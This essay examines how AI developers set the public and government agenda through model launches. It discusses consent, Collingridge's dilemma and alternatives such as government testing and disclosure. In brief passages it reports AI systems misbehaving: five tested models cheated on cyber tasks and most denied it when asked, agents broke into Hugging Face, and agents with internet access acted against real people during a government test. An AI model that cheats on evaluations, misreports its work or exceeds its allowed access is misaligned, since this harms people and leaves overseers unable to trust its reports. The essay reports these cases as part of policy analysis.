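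Much better evidence came thirty years later, when Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020. They found that issues essentially compete for the American public's attention and that the balance between competition and cooperation had not changed over time. Issues involving materialistic values were more likely to compete, while issues involving postmaterialistic values, such as self-expression, were more likely to reinforce one another. Zhu and other colleagues had already found both patterns on social media, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*.

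AI probably competes with health care and crime for a place among voters' priorities, but it can also benefit from coverage of another issue, as the recession did in 1990. American states passed laws on data centres partly because people were already worried about their electricity bills.

A company that draws attention to AI is therefore probably taking some of that attention from other issues, though each AI story does not displace exactly one other story. It is unknown which issues lost attention to ChatGPT in 2023. Zhu's early tests suggest that studies of a single issue overstate the effect of coverage on public concern by 30% to 78%, so studies that follow AI alone call for caution.

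### The case for letting developers raise the alarm

A developer knows what its model can do before anyone else. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Mythos, the US Treasury secretary would have had no reason to call in the banks that week. Officials who hear nothing from developers have to learn from accidents, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

But private briefings would also solve this problem. To justify a public launch, its defenders have to show that people who use the product learn something they wouldn't learn from a briefing.

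ChatGPT's first week is good evidence that people can learn about a model's limitations by using it. In *ChatGPT and the Ethics of Deployment and Disclosure*, Raicu complains that OpenAI put the chatbot's limitations far down its announcement, below several buttons inviting people to try it. The first limitation listed was that ChatGPT sometimes gives plausible but wrong answers. Users found this out for themselves. By 5 December 2022, five days after launch, the programmers' website Stack Overflow had banned ChatGPT's answers because too many were wrong. Raicu tells the story to criticise OpenAI, but it also shows how little control the company had over what people learned.

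A demonstration run by the company is less useful than one where people choose the questions themselves, because it is easier to spin. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* describes an event at the US Capitol in 2023, where Sam Altman showed ChatGPT to members of Congress and other guests. Many of them reacted "as if they had just witnessed a magic show".

Public access also lets outsiders check a company's claims. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 23 July, the American and British governments' testing centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which compares K3 with other models on the hacking test ExploitBench.

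Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher with no product to sell, also favors releasing technology gradually while watching for harm. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of using it to assess its risks and benefits. He considers introducing such a technology a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one. He thinks prediction can remove only some of the uncertainty and may draw attention to thrilling but unlikely dangers. His example is "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet, which distracted people from more pressing questions about nanotechnology.

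That is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. But van de Poel sets 16 conditions, including democratic approval and protection for vulnerable people, and much of the criticism of developers is that they have not met such conditions.

### Who chooses the subject, and who profits

A developer decides when to launch and which dangers to talk about, and it profits from the attention. Oxford Political Review argues that governments nevertheless treat technology executives as impartial experts. A White House meeting on AI infrastructure in September 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, but nobody from universities or civil society. A year earlier, 13 of the 22 reported guests at a closed Senate meeting on regulating AI were heads of technology companies.

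The best reply to concerns about companies' influence is that many others compete with them to set the agenda. The pause letter came from a non-profit, DeepSeek turned an American debate about costs into one about China, and bereaved parents did more than any developer to bring about California's companion-chatbot laws. President Trump put "woke AI" high in his Action Plan although few organisations had asked for it.

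This reply is more convincing about which subjects reach the agenda than about when they do, because a campaign group can write an open letter but can't launch a frontier model. Once Grok was producing images of real people undressed, xAI could not stop the public from talking about them, but it had chosen the week the problem began. Parents and regulators could only respond, and they started with less information than the company had.

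A company's financial interest is a reason to check what it says, but it doesn't make a warning false, as the Mythos case showed. The conflict of interest is a better objection to the government meetings, where people who might have challenged the companies weren't present.

### Consent

Most people affected by a launch have no say in it. Raicu argues that OpenAI seems to have overlooked students and teachers when it released ChatGPT, although it could easily have foreseen that students would hand in the chatbot's work as their own. Two months later, the company wrote that it was talking to educators. It also released a tool for detecting AI-written text. In OpenAI's own tests, the tool caught only 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Raicu thinks OpenAI could have consulted teachers first, or waited until it had a better detector.

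OpenAI asked ChatGPT's users for feedback, but Cooper (2023) points out in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology* that users could only approve or disapprove of a particular answer and suggest a better one. They could not discuss with one another where the chatbot should be used, and a teacher who never used it had no say. Cooper concludes that a small group of developers can't give such a system democratic legitimacy, however carefully they choose its content filters.

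Van de Poel gives the best answer to the demand for consent. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology will affect. Even if someone could, requiring each person's consent would give everyone a veto, however large the benefits to others. Informed consent also requires information about risks, and for a really new technology that information may not exist yet.

He would still hold developers to conditions in place of individual consent. He wants people to know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw from it, and he wants a democratically legitimate body to approve it. Because a majority might approve something that ruins a few people's lives, he also wants protection for the vulnerable, a fair division of risks and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm.

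ChatGPT's launch met few of these conditions. No public body approved it, and teachers who declined to use the chatbot still had pupils who used it. Grok's image editor did worse, because strangers on X could still use it to undress a woman in a photo after she had left the site. Van de Poel's argument refutes the demand that everybody agree before a launch, but it also shows how much a developer could do without that agreement.

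### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described a related problem in a 1980 book on the social control of technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Later the effects are clear, but people depend on the technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the first half of the problem: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

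A launch produces the missing knowledge by spreading the technology, so it eases one half of the dilemma and worsens the other. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) warns that generative AI has spread so fast that it may become entrenched before anyone has examined it properly. According to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), many of generative AI's risks became apparent only after systems were in wide use. Tech Policy Press' *What Generative AI Reveals About the Limits of Technological Innovation* objects to the cycle in which people adopt a product, journalists and experts uncover the harm, and legislators act late. It favors having society decide collectively where to draw the line.

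The EU gave providers of older general-purpose models two extra years to comply with its rules, which is a small example of the problem. This was reasonable because businesses had built services on those models, but it also rewarded companies for launching before the rules applied.

Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite the problem and neglect the remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, manage their dependence on any one of them, and prefer decisions they can correct later.

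By that standard, how a company releases its model matters a great deal. A model that runs on the company's own computers is fairly easy to correct, while nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 for every customer, but the model had been on sale for only three days. The technical step would be the same for ChatGPT, but any government would find it much harder to switch off a service that hundreds of millions of people have come to rely on.

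I find this the hardest objection to answer. The other objections mostly call for better behaviour at launch, but even a well-run launch can make people dependent on a product before anyone knows whether they should be. The best reply is that companies should start small and expand only as evidence comes in, which van de Poel also recommends, but a company competing for customers has a strong incentive not to wait.

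### Informing the public without a launch

Governments can also learn about AI from tests, without waiting for a product. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 1 December, describes one such test. Zero Energy is a simulated computer network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

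The institute ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers use the models with safeguards on, so a launch would not have shown them this result. Officials need to know it because somebody may get round the safeguards or steal the model. The institute also looks for faults that a company has little reason to advertise. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the institute had tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated. Most of the models did not admit it when asked.

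Government testing can itself cause harm. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during one of its tests, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, reconsidered their design, and was able to resume most of its work by 1 October.

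Independent evaluators can check both companies and governments. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from cyber tests into a single index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best model with published weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The AI Security Institute separately put the gap for two other open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. When a company withholds a model because it is good at hacking, defenders may therefore have only about half a year before anybody can download something similar. Epoch could not have made the comparison if nobody had released any models, so independent evaluation complements launches but can't entirely replace them.

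A third method is to require companies to publish what they know. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to tell investors about their risks, which helps explain the warning in Anthropic's leaked prospectus. But disclosures written for investors contain little about the effects on people such as teenagers and teachers.

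Structured public deliberation has the weakest record of the four. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which reports the experiment, acknowledges that it did not address public input into other important parts of AI development. In August 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. Most agreed with the company's written rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where participants disagreed. This was closer to a survey than to the discussion among affected people that Cooper wants. In both cases a company chose the question and did not ask whether to release the model.

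| Method | Example from 2025 or 2026 | What it revealed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | The Zero Energy test | Two models could break into a well-defended network | Needs the developer's cooperation to remove safeguards |
| Independent evaluation | Epoch AI's cyber index | Open models were 6–7 months behind | Needs access to the models |
| Mandatory disclosure | Anthropic's prospectus | The company warned investors of catastrophic risks | Written for investors |
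| Public deliberation | OpenAI's consultation on its rules | Most participants agreed with the rules | The company chose the question |

These methods are better at producing knowledge than at drawing attention. A minister may read a report on a simulated network, but most voters won't, while hundreds of millions of people have tried ChatGPT. Still, a company can reach the government agenda without a mass launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

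### Conditions for more acceptable influence

Van de Poel wrote his conditions for technology in general, and they do not cover lobbying. Developers would meet most of the objections to their influence on the agenda if they gave advance notice, allowed outside verification and disclosed their lobbying positions. A fourth condition, the ability to reverse a release, addresses Collingridge's dilemma.

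Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government advance notice of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. Developers less often warn the people affected. Anthropic set the best example so far by warning many of the companies that would have to repair their software. OpenAI gave teachers no warning in 2022. xAI has the worst record of the three, since X left Grok out of its EU risk reports.

Anthropic and OpenAI do fairly well on outside verification of hacking risks, because the British institute has tested models from both. Google DeepMind has a research agreement with the institute, but that is less than letting it check a particular model before launch. Google, Meta and xAI also promised independent audits in the White House accord of September 2026, but the promise is too recent to count for much yet. DeepSeek and Moonshot meet the condition by publishing weights that anyone can test, though only after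 release. There is much less outside verification for harms other than hacking. For example, the public estimate of how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal intent came from OpenAI itself.

Publishing a model's weights makes a company's claims easy to check, but the company can't undo the release. DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore can't fully satisfy the conditions of verifiability and reversibility with the same open release. Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw a hosted model, though neither has yet had to withdraw one of its most widely used products.

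No developer fully discloses its lobbying positions. American law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they lobby on, but not which side they take. OpenAI came closest when it named the California bills it supported, but its 2022 paper on the EU AI Act became public only through a freedom of information request. Outsiders saw Anthropic's draft bill only because it leaked.

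A company could meet this condition by publishing any draft law or position paper on the day it gives the document to officials. Even if companies don't, governments can publish what they receive, as the White House did with the comments on its AI Action Plan.
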